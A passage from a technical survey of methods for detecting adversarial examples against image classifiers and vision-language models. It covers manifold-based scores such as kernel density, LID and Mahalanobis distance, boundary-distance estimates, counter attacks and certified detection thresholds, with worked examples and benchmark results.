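Feinman and colleagues treat each class as having its own part of the data manifold, and they distinguish three places where an off-manifold adversarial example could be. It could be far from the part of the class the network now predicts. It could also be near that part and near the decision boundary, or near that part but far from the boundary, for instance in a pocket of space that the network labels wrongly. Their detector has one score for inputs far from the manifold and another for inputs near the boundary, but an input in a pocket is hard to detect with either.

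The score for distance from the manifold is a kernel density estimate in the last hidden layer. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features and $X_t$ the set of training images in the predicted class $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its features are very close to those of the input and almost 0 if they are far away. For an altered cat image that the network labels "dog", the sum runs over the training images of dogs, so the input will get a low density if its features still look partly like a cat's. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. If it is too small, the density is a set of isolated spikes with gaps where clean images may fall, and if it is too large, the density hardly varies.

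The other score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's hidden units. Feinman and colleagues leave it on at test time, run the same input 50 times and measure how much the class probabilities $\hat{y}_i$ vary:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^\top \hat{y}_i - \bar{y}^\top \bar{y}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i, \qquad T = 50.$$

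A class contributes a variance of 0.16 if half of the runs give it a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, and zero if every run gives it 0.99. Near the decision boundary, a small disturbance of the network can change the predicted class, so this score is more like boundary distance than manifold distance.

Uncertainty also fails on images pushed well past the decision boundary, where a boundary score would be expected to fail. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of an iterative attack on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped at the first misclassification, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83% of cases, and density was lower in 76%. When the attack continued well past the boundary, uncertainty was higher in only 4% of cases, and density was lower in 99%. The longer attack in the worked example showed the same pattern.

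Logistic regression combines the two scores, using a weight for each that it learns from labelled examples. The combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, where its weakest result was 0.72 against the one-step attack. The regression learned its weights from adversarial examples made with all of the attacks in the test, so Feinman and colleagues' description of the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm is true only of the two scores.

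### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density measures how much data is near a point, but not how that data is arranged. Ma and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a normal point and an adversarial point both have 50 neighbours within the same radius, the same mean distance to their nearest neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). Their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) differs, at about 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

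LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a space of $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^m$, so the growth rate gives the dimension. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the theoretical LID is the limit as $r$ goes to zero. In practice Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

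$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose an input has three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 4. The logarithms of the ratios are −1.386, −0.693 and 0, their mean is −0.693, and the estimate is 1.44. If the input then moves by 4 at right angles to the directions to its neighbours, the distances become 4.12, 4.47 and 5.66 by Pythagoras, and the estimate rises to 5.4. The move lengthens all the distances but brings their ratios closer to 1, as if the neighbours filled a space of more dimensions. Since only ratios enter the formula, making every distance ten times larger would leave LID unchanged, so LID is not itself a distance.

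Ma and colleagues expect high values for a related reason. An attacker can usually change every pixel, so perturbations can vary along every dimension of the input space, while clean data vary along far fewer. They also expect an adversarial example's neighbours to come from the manifolds of more than one class, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

To build a detector, Ma and colleagues computed the LID of an input at every layer, using its nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean training images, and gave the results to a logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 they used 20 neighbours, but a batch of 100 contains only about ten images of each class. Even a clean image's neighbours therefore nearly always include other classes, so the estimate is not very local. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is unstable on such small samples and found that batches of 1,000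 could improve detection.

The regression is trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images. When the adversarial images used for training and testing both came from Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, LID had an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.938 for density and dropout uncertainty combined. When the adversarial images used for training came only from the one-step attack, LID's AUROC against Carlini and Wagner's attack fell to 0.933.

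In the same transfer test, dropout uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.027 against the iterative attack that continues past the boundary, so it separated adversarial from clean inputs almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. The detector had learned from one-step attacks to classify uncertain inputs as adversarial, but the iterative attack produced inputs with lower uncertainty than clean ones.

### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

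Lee and colleagues summarise each class by the mean of its features, $\mu_c$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the classes together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (\phi(x_i) - \mu_c)(\phi(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class is then

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures each departure from the mean relative to how much clean data vary in that direction, so a departure of a given size produces a larger distance where clean features vary little.

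Take two features, each with variance 1 and with covariance 0.8 between them, so that they usually rise and fall together. The inverse matrix is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose class A has mean (0, 0) and class B has mean (4, 4). For an input with features (1, 1), the squared distance to A is $(1 - 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 1.1$ and to B it is 10, so $D^2 = 1.1$. For an input with features (1, −1), the squared distance to A is $(1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10$ and to B it is 27.8, so $D^2 = 10$. Both inputs are the same straight-line distance from A, but the second input's features don't follow their usual relation. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance of a clean input to its own class exceeds 9.21 only 1% of the time, so a threshold of 9.21 gives an FPR of at most 1% and flags the second input.

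Softmax confidence, by contrast, would be higher for the abnormal input (1, −1) than for (1, 1). With equally common Gaussian classes that share a covariance, the log-odds in favour of A are half the difference between the two squared distances. This gives (1, 1) a 98.8% probability of belonging to A and (1, −1) a 99.99% probability. Lee and colleagues remark that a classifier can be highly confident about an abnormal input that lies far from the decision boundary.

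The same algebra is their reason for assuming Gaussian features. With a shared covariance, the probability of class $c$ is a softmax of

$$\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c,$$

where $\pi_c$ is how common the class is. This has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier. The inference does not run backwards, however, since a network with a softmax layer can have features of any distribution, and Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They offer as evidence that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is as accurate as the network's own softmax. But this tests whether the distances rank the classes correctly. It does not test how often clean inputs land far from every class, which is what determines a detector's false positive rate.

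Before scoring, the full method shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the features closer to the nearest class mean. Lee and colleagues found that this can better separate normal from abnormal inputs. The method also computes the distance at several layers and adds the results, using weights from a logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, its AUROC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.958, compared with 0.822 for LID and 0.559 for kernel density with predictive uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues tuned the method only on one-step attacks, its AUROC was still 0.939 against Carlini and Wagner's attack but fell from 0.916 to 0.781 against DeepFool.

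LID's 0.822 here is far below the 0.989 that Ma and colleagues reported for it on the same dataset. The networks and attack settings differed, so a method's score in one paper is a poor guide to its score in another. All these figures are also for attackers who ignore the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a detector-aware attack cut Mahalanobis detection of heavily altered images from 100% to 0%.

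The more recent *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* questions the covariance estimate, arguing that classes may vary in different ways and that a few contaminated examples can distort an ordinary covariance matrix. In one dimension, for example, adding a single outlier 30 units from the mean to 99 normal values with variance 1 raises the variance to about 10, which shrinks every squared distance about tenfold. The paper proposes giving each class its own matrix, with a part common to all classes, and estimating it from the most tightly clustered subset of examples or from the individual features that look uncontaminated.

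### Autoencoders and maps at each layer

Wójcik and colleagues fit an autoencoder instead of a Gaussian to the clean features at the end of each main block of the network. Each autoencoder's reconstruction error estimates the input's distance from the manifold, and the length of its latent vector indicates how unusual the input's position along the manifold is.

They expected movement away from the manifold to matter more than movement along it, and in most of their tests the reconstruction error was the better detector. PGD on a ResNet was an exception. With CIFAR-10, a detector trained only on reconstruction errors had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.91 for one trained only on latent lengths.

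Their experiments also show what a detector loses without adversarial examples. In one setting, the final classifier trained on clean and adversarial inputs together. In the other, an Isolation Forest, a method that learns what is normal from normal data alone, saw only clean images. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the same two numbers from each autoencoder, the AUROC values were:

| Attack | Trained with adversarial examples | Trained on clean images only |
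|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Iterative, fixed budget | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| PGD | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The features and autoencoders are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the last stage. This difference is small for the attacks that are easiest to catch and 13 to 20 percentage points for the others.

Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, compress the features before estimating their density. They use t-SNE, which places points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. For every class and monitored layer, they learn a map from the features to this small space and fit a kernel density to the clean images in it. A final network receives the class scores from all the layers. A clean image tends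 to score high for its class at every monitored layer, while an adversarial one loses that high score at some layer.

The maps separate adversarial images from clean ones only if they are learned from both. When Crecchi and colleagues learned a map of MNIST features from clean images alone, adversarial images landed among the clean ones, but when they trained on both kinds, the two formed separate clusters. This is probably because a map learned from clean data keeps the directions in which those data vary and discards the rest, including any that would show a departure from the manifold. The clean-only map does not show that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, although Crecchi and colleagues take their results as support for that view. Training with Carlini and Wagner's attack also protected the classifier against one-step, iterative and PGD attacks, keeping its average accuracy above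 0.8 on MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

### Which methods have seen an attack

All of these methods describe normal data with clean images, but most of them use adversarial examples somewhere else:

| Method | Takes from clean data | Takes from adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Stored features of each class | Nothing alone; weights when combined with dropout uncertainty |
| LID | A reference batch | Number of neighbours and layer weights |
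| Mahalanobis | Class means and covariances | Layer weights and size of the pixel shift |
| Layer-wise autoencoders | The autoencoders | The final classifier, in one of two versions |
| t-SNE with density | The densities | The maps |

Using adversarial examples to choose layer weights affects a method's AUROC, because the weights change how the detector ranks inputs. A method whose weights were fitted to the same attack used in the test therefore has an advantage over one trained only on clean data, such as MagNet. Using adversarial examples only to pick a threshold does not affect AUROC, which covers every threshold.

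*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) fits six standard detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, to clean data and averages each one's AUROC over 16 attacks on AlexNet, an early image classifier, with CIFAR-10. Five of the six did better on features from the layer before the output than on all the hidden layers concatenated or on the paper's proposed representation. But the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, which fits a separate logistic regression for each attack, beat all three representations.

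### Vision-language models

These methods were developed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models such as CLIP instead map images and texts to vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space, and label an image by finding the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. *GeoDetect* applies four of the scores to these embeddings: LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, and the mean distance to the $k$ nearest clean embeddings.

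Its argument starts from the observation that these embeddings are very uneven, with most of their variation in a few directions. This leaves many directions that clean data rarely use. *GeoDetect* models an attacker who maximises the squared Mahalanobis length of the change, $(z'-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z'-z)$, and derives the altered embedding

$$z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

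This multiplies the embedding's component in each direction by $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the variance of clean data in that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, a component of 3 in a direction of variance 9 shrinks to 0.3, while a component of 0.32 in a direction of variance 0.1 only shrinks to 0.29. The low-variance direction now makes up almost half of the sum of the two components, up from about a tenth.

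The derivation partly assumes its conclusion, because Mahalanobis length by definition gives more weight to movement in low-variance directions, whereas a real attacker is trying to change the model's output. The rare component also gains only in relative terms. *GeoDetect* then states that off-manifold embeddings have a larger expected distance to random clean embeddings than on-manifold ones do, which is not true of every manifold. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the centre is off the manifold but has an average distance of 1 to the data, compared with 1.27 for a point on the circle. The result must therefore depend on further assumptions, such as *GeoDetect*'s assumption that embeddings are Gaussian.

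In a version of CLIP tested on ImageNet photographs, adversarial embeddings had more of their energy in the directions where clean data vary least. They also had larger reconstruction errors when projected onto the ten leading directions, where clean data vary most. However, the clean and adversarial distributions differed most along the leading directions, so the attacks did not move the embeddings only into directions where clean data vary little.

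Detection on this CLIP model was close to perfect. On ImageNet, the AUROC for an attack on the image embedding was 0.993 for LID, 0.997 for nearest neighbours, 0.966 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.987 for kernel density. ALBEF, a model that fuses image and text in a further network, was harder to protect:

| Score, ALBEF on ImageNet | Attack on the image embedding | Attack on the fused embedding |
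|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.919 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.986 | 0.519 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| Kernel density | 0.968 | 0.668 |

All the scores except LID use only the image encoder's output, so an attack aimed at the fused embedding can take effect after the encoder and change that output less. Even Mahalanobis distance, the best of the four, has an FPR of 65% at a TPR of 95% in the right-hand column. On TCL, another fused model, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 0.33 in matching photographs with captions. Altered images tended to be closer to their clean neighbours than unaltered images were, the opposite of what the theory predicts. LID reached 0.85 in the same test, but its logistic regression was trained on adversarial examples.

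### Recent benchmarks of the Mahalanobis score

The 2018 methods do worse in newer tests on ordinary classifiers, which include a wider range of attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) used the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline against 13 attacks, by default with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The detector classified 91.3% of inputs correctly for PGD, 73.6% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 68.9% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Its accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.7% for blurring, rotation, single-pixel changes and changes to an image's frequencies. Blurring and rotation are not slight perturbations in the usual sense, so the detector's failures on them are less informative about adversarial examples than its middling results on AutoAttack.

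Kaul and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the Mahalanobis detector scored between 0.65 and 0.67 for all six attacks. If half the test set is clean, a detector that flags every input scores 0.67, so the Mahalanobis detector may not have been distinguishing adversarial inputs from clean ones at all.

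Both this benchmark and *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested the Mahalanobis score against their own methods, which gave the researchers little reason to tune it well. The latter, a study of medical scans, found the score less accurate than the new method on every network, with more false positives. The study computed the score from three layers of each convolutional network but only one layer of the vision transformer, because using more would have taken too much computation. The score depends on combining layers, so using only one put it at a real disadvantage on the transformer.

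## Estimating the distance to the decision boundary

The detectors described so far all need a model of normal data, in pixels or in features. Advocates of boundary detectors think the classifier alone is enough. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. Training lowers the classifier's loss on each example over many passes, so clean inputs usually end up fairly far from the decision boundary. Attackers want changes that people won't notice, so they pursue small perturbations, pay little attention to how stable the wrong label is, and tend to stop just past the boundary.

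An adversarial example's distance from the decision boundary depends on the attacker's method. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) point out that this distance varies even among attackers who have no access to the classifier's gradients. LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels at a time according to the classifier's confidence, ends relatively far from the boundary. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels but includes a binary search towards the original image, so it ends close to the boundary.

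### Margin divided by gradient norm

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, call an exact solution for the smallest label-changing perturbation infeasible in deep networks. The cheapest estimate treats the classifier as linear near the input. Let $m_k(x) = f_{\hat{k}}(x) - f_k(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over class $k$. For a small change $r$,

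$$m_k(x+r) \approx m_k(x) + \nabla m_k(x)^\top r.$$

The label changes when the lead reaches zero, so $\nabla m_k(x)^\top r$ has to equal $-m_k(x)$. A change of length $\|r\|_2$ can lower the lead by at most $\|\nabla m_k(x)\|_2\|r\|_2$, and does so when it points directly against the gradient. The shortest sufficient change therefore has length $m_k(x)/\|\nabla m_k(x)\|_2$, and the estimated boundary distance is the smallest such value over all the other classes:

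$$\hat{b}(x) = \min_{k \neq \hat{k}} \frac{m_k(x)}{\|\nabla m_k(x)\|_2}.$$

The class with the nearest boundary is not always the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 1, its boundary is about 2 away, while a class that trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 3 has a boundary only about 1 away. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, the estimate uses the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, which gives 0.167 in the worked example.

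Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, derive a similar estimate from the loss $\ell$:

$$\varepsilon(x) = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|},$$

where $\ell_0$ is the smallest loss at which the classifier gets the image wrong. A detector doesn't know the true label, so it would have to compute the loss for the predicted one.

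The loss-based estimate is accurate only near the boundary. Take a linear two-class classifier whose lead $m$ has a gradient norm of 1, with the usual cross-entropy loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. An input at a true distance of 0.1 gets an estimate of 0.103, but one at a distance of 5 gets 103, because the loss is almost flat where the classifier is confident. The error matters if the distance itself is needed, but has little effect on a detector that only ranks inputs, since the order stays the same in this example. The gradient norm of the loss could also serve as a simpler score, since it is about 75 times larger at the boundary than at a distance of 5. Finlay and colleagues report that gradient norms can be used to detect attacks.

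### Repeating the linear step

A single linear step can overestimate or underestimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose the lead along some path is $e^{-t} - 0.5$, where $t$ is the distance travelled. The boundary is at $t = \ln 2$, or about 0.693, but the linear estimate from the start is 0.5 because the slope flattens along the way.

DeepFool corrects this by repeating the step. In the form that Morimoto and colleagues set out, each round computes the ratio above for every other class, picks the class $l$ with the smallest ratio, and moves the input by

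$$r = -\frac{m_l(x)}{\|\nabla m_l(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m_l(x).$$

In the example, the rounds reach 0.5, 0.676 and 0.693. They approach the boundary without crossing it, so the label changes only because DeepFool adds an extra 2%.

DeepFool overshoots instead when the lead falls at an increasing rate. If the lead is $1 - t^2$ and the input is at $t = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5 away but the first step is 0.75 long. The step changes the label, so the algorithm stops. A binary search back along the step would recover the right distance. Even without that search, the length of the perturbation is an upper bound on the distance. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues designed in 2019 to find smaller perturbations can tighten this bound.

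For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew smoothly and slowly with each new direction, and in most cases the boundary also stayed close between these directions. An attack that finds only the tenth-best direction should therefore not overestimate the distance by much.

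They also found that adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, moves the boundary farther from the data and flattens it. Linear estimates should then give a more accurate direction to the boundary. But the scores can still be nonlinear between the input and a flat boundary. In the example with $e^{-t} - 0.5$, the single-step estimate would be 28% too small even if the boundary were perfectly flat.

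### CLEVER

CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance. If the predicted class leads by $m$ and that lead shrinks by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the boundary is at least $m/L$ away. Finlay and colleagues explain why a reliable value of $L$ is hard to obtain. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives a valid value, but it can be too large by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers. The largest gradient over the training images can be far too small, because the gradient may be larger between those images.

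CLEVER therefore samples gradients at random points around the input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope nearby. In the example with $e^{-t} - 0.5$, the steepest slope within a distance of 1 is 2.72, on the side away from the boundary. The resulting bound is 0.18, about a quarter of the true distance.

Because CLEVER relies on sampling, its bound is also not guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues cite a paper titled *Gradient masking causes CLEVER to overestimate adversarial perturbation size*. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are uninformative, for instance close to zero around an input. CLEVER then estimates a gentle slope and a distant boundary.

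The larger obstacle to using CLEVER in a detector is computing time. On one GTX 1080 graphics card, Zhao and colleagues needed about 450 seconds to compute the score for an MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 133 days. Considering only one alternative class cut the times to 50 and 128 seconds. They used CLEVER to compare the boundary distances of clean and attacked images, and looked for a faster method for the detector itself.

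### Attacking the input a second time

The defender can run an attack on every incoming image and measure how large a perturbation it needs to change the predicted class. In the worked example, this counter attack would need a perturbation of 0.196 for the clean point and 0.004 for the point that DeepFool had already moved. Worzyk and Kramer proposed the idea in 2018, and later work measured the resulting change in the classifier's probabilities instead of the change in the image. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) gave a theory for the Carlini–Wagner attack in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*.

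The theory covers the $\ell_2$ version with $\kappa = 0$ and no target class. Once the image has crossed the boundary, the penalty for keeping the original label is zero, so minimizing the perturbation moves the image back towards the original. On the original side, the heavily weighted penalty pushes it out again. A successful attack can therefore converge only to a point $x^*$ on the boundary. In practice the attacker stops after a finite number of steps, less than some distance $\varepsilon$ from $x^*$.

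The counter attack starts from there. Rottmann and colleagues prove that it never goes farther than $3\varepsilon$ from $x^*$, so the perturbation it finds is at most $4\varepsilon$ long. The proof applies to ReLU networks, which divide the input space into flat-sided regions and compute a linear function on each. It needs the following conditions:

- The original attack succeeded and ran long enough that the ball of radius $3\varepsilon$ around $x^*$ contains only regions that meet at $x^*$.
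- The lead has a non-zero gradient in each region, and no edge between regions coincides with the decision boundary.
- The counter attack takes small enough steps, gives enough weight to changing the label, and stops as soon as the label changes.

As the original attack runs longer, $\varepsilon$ and the size of the counter attack's perturbation both shrink to zero. A clean image's distance to the boundary does not change, and the probability that the image lies exactly on the boundary is zero. The AUROC of the perturbation size therefore tends to 1.

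The theorem requires only that clean images are not on the boundary, however close they are, so it is very general in the limit but uninformative about any particular attack. If every attack overshot the boundary by 2% of the image's starting distance, an image that started at a distance of 1 would end at 0.02, farther from the boundary than a clean image at 0.01. How well a detector does against a real attack depends on how precisely the attacker minimises the perturbation and how widely clean distances vary. The theorem also doesn't cover high-confidence attacks, in which $\kappa$ is positive. Rottmann and colleagues left that case for later work, although they expected some trace of the attack's efficiency to remain.

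They first tested the theory on two interlocking half-moons in the plane, with a network of eight hidden units, where they could check the conditions. Detection became perfect as the number of attack steps grew, up to 2,048. For images they could not check the conditions, so they ran both attacks for 1,000 steps with default settings. They divided the test images into two groups, attacked one group, and compared the counter attack's perturbations in both. When the original attack and the counter attack used the same norm, the AUROC values were:

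| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 0.919 | 0.987 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.963 | 0.956 |

When the two attacks used different norms, the highest value was 0.997, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's norm. For the $\ell_2$ attack on CIFAR-10, a threshold chosen for overall accuracy flagged 96.1% of attacked images and 3.8% of clean ones.

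The counter attack also tends to restore the original label. It did so for 99.9% of the $\ell_2$ examples on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 73.3% when the original attack had targeted a particular wrong class. Morimoto and colleagues use this to correct labels after a detector has flagged an input. The detector is needed because the same procedure would give a clean image a wrong label. Across three image datasets and seven untargeted attacks, attacking the image again recovered the right label at least 91% of the time.

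### Counting the steps: Attack as Defense

Zhao and colleagues' detector counts the steps an attack needs to change the label, rather than measuring the perturbation. If each step changes every pixel by at most $\alpha$ and the attack succeeds after $n$ steps, the boundary is at most $n\alpha$ away in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The count therefore gives a coarse upper bound on the boundary distance.

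They chose the attacks by experiment, running eight of them on clean and adversarial MNIST images. The one-step method was useless because it takes the same time on every input. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave unstable results, since its binary search for a smaller perturbation continues after the label has changed and may stop at a bottleneck. It suits Rottmann and colleagues, who measure the perturbation's size, better than a detector that measures effort. LocalSearch failed too often. Four attacks remained:

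- the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the one-step attack in small steps;
- a version of BIM for the $\ell_2$ norm;
- JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels at a time;
- the boundary attack, which sees only the classifier's labels and moves a misclassified image closer and closer to the input.

Running time distinguished clean from adversarial images, but it varied with the computer's load, so Zhao and colleagues switched to counting iterations. They also raised BIM's limit from 10 iterations to 500, to make the differences larger, and stopped the attack as soon as the label changed.

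The simpler of their two decision rules uses only clean inputs. The designer attacks 1,000 clean images, records the number of iterations $n$ for each, and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the counts are not roughly normal, a Box–Cox power transformation makes them more so. A new input gets the z-score

$$z = \frac{n - \mu}{\sigma},$$

and the detector flags it if $z$ is below $-1.28$, a value that 10% of a normal distribution falls under. If clean images needed 100 iterations on average with a standard deviation of 40, the detector would flag every input whose label changed in fewer than 49. A combined detector runs all four attacks and accepts an input if at least two of them classify it as clean.

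The nearest-neighbour rule also needs adversarial examples. It stores the counts of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, finds the 100 stored counts closest to the new one, and flags the input if most of them belong to adversarial images. When all four attacks are used, each image has four counts, and the rule averaged 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on ImageNet. The z-score rule did about as well or better, so adversarial training examples seem to add little here. Not needing them is an advantage over many feature-based detectors, which lost accuracy without them.

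The cost depends heavily on the attack. These are the average numbers of queries to the classifier, for adversarial images and then for clean ones:

| Attack used by the detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, $\ell_\infty$ | 16 / 148 | 14 / 65 | 1 / 4 |
| BIM, $\ell_2$ | 38 / 352 | 29 / 129 | 1 / 7 |
| JSMA | 20 / 240 | 6 / 33 | 6 / 67 |
| Boundary attack | 92 / 319 | 252 / 744 | 143 / 451 |

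Clean images take more computation because they are harder to attack, which is a drawback for a system whose inputs are mostly clean. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting the number of iterations. If the attack has not succeeded by the time it passes the threshold, the detector can accept the input without finishing the attack. On CIFAR-10 the threshold for BIM was 35, so no image would need many more than 35 queries. The thresholds in these tests allowed many false positives, with rates of up to 26% on CIFAR-10 and about 10% to 12% on ImageNet.

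BIM takes so few iterations on ImageNet that the designer can't tune the false positive rate finely. If the threshold is two iterations, the only nearby settings are one and three. Smaller steps would give a finer scale but take more queries.

### A fixed search radius

A detector from October 2026 does not count steps or minimise anything. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, ask the defender to declare the largest perturbation $\varepsilon$ that the system should withstand. The detector then attacks the input $z$ for up to ten steps without going farther than $\varepsilon$, and obtains a second point $z'$. Writing $q$ for the lead of the label given to $z$ over its strongest rival, it estimates the slope $L'$ from the two points and flags the input if

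$$q(z) + q(z') \leq c L' \varepsilon, \qquad L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{c\,\varepsilon},$$

where $c = \sqrt{2}$. (The general formula divides by the distance between the points if that exceeds $\varepsilon$, but the search never goes that far.) Substituting $L'$ into the condition leaves $q(z') \leq 0$. The basic detector therefore flags an input exactly when its own ten-step attack changes the label within a distance of $\varepsilon$. The slope estimate drops out of the decision, though it matters for the guarantees that the paper derives from margins.

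The threshold is the declared budget, so the designer doesn't choose a false positive rate. With an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 15.3% of clean images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05, 29.5% at 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. Given the simplified condition, the ten-step attack found a boundary within those distances for the same shares of clean images.

A refined version also moves the input to a nearby point where the classifier is more confident, and takes the distance to that point into account. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared it with Attack as Defense on ImageNet, using a vision transformer. At a budget of 0.1, the refined version detected 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3.6%, while Attack as Defense detected 89.5% with a rate of 11.2%. At a budget of 1.0, the refined version detected 99.3% and Attack as Defense 93.1%, but the refined version's false positive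 rate rose to 26.6% while the rate for Attack as Defense stayed at 11.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the refined version, because its declared budget matched the attack's budget in each test and Attack as Defense was run without that information.

The basic version took 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image on a V100 graphics card, and the refined version took about twice as long. This is thousands of times faster than CLEVER, even allowing for the better hardware.

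### What a boundary detector still needs

A detector that estimates distance to the decision boundary doesn't need a manifold model, so its designer doesn't have to train a generator, store and search training images, or worry about the model falsely connecting separate classes. Rottmann and colleagues draw this contrast with the detector of Jha and colleagues.

The detector needs access to the classifier instead. Three of the four attacks in Attack as Defense use gradients, but Zhao and colleagues note that they need only an interface that returns scores and gradients, not the network's parameters. The boundary attack needs only labels, but it takes an average of 744 queries for a clean CIFAR-10 image.

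Designers still need clean inputs, either to set the threshold under the z-score rule or to find out how many false alarms a declared budget will cause. As with feature-based detectors, designers have to measure these inputs again whenever the classifier is retrained.

A boundary detector also depends on how far the classifier keeps clean inputs from the boundary. One CIFAR-10 network that Zhao and colleagues tested was only 80.3% accurate, and many clean images were easy to attack. Against the one-step attack on that network, the AUROC of their four step counts was between 0.65 and 0.71. Adversarial training can help. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues applied it to their CIFAR-10 network, the refined detector's false positive rate at a budget of 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and it still caught at least 99% of attacks.

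## Boundary thresholds that guarantee detection

A boundary detector catches every successful attack within the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ if it flags every input whose boundary distance $b$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a clean input $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the classifier gives them different labels. Then $x$ is a point within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$ that has a different label, so $b(x') \leq \varepsilon$ and the detector flags $x'$. The detector also flags every clean input within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary.

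*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which the detector misses no attacks but raises some false alarms. The guarantee holds for any attack within $\varepsilon$, regardless of how the attacker found $x'$ or how confident the classifier is in the wrong label. It does not cover inputs that the classifier got wrong before anyone altered them.

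### What the guarantee costs

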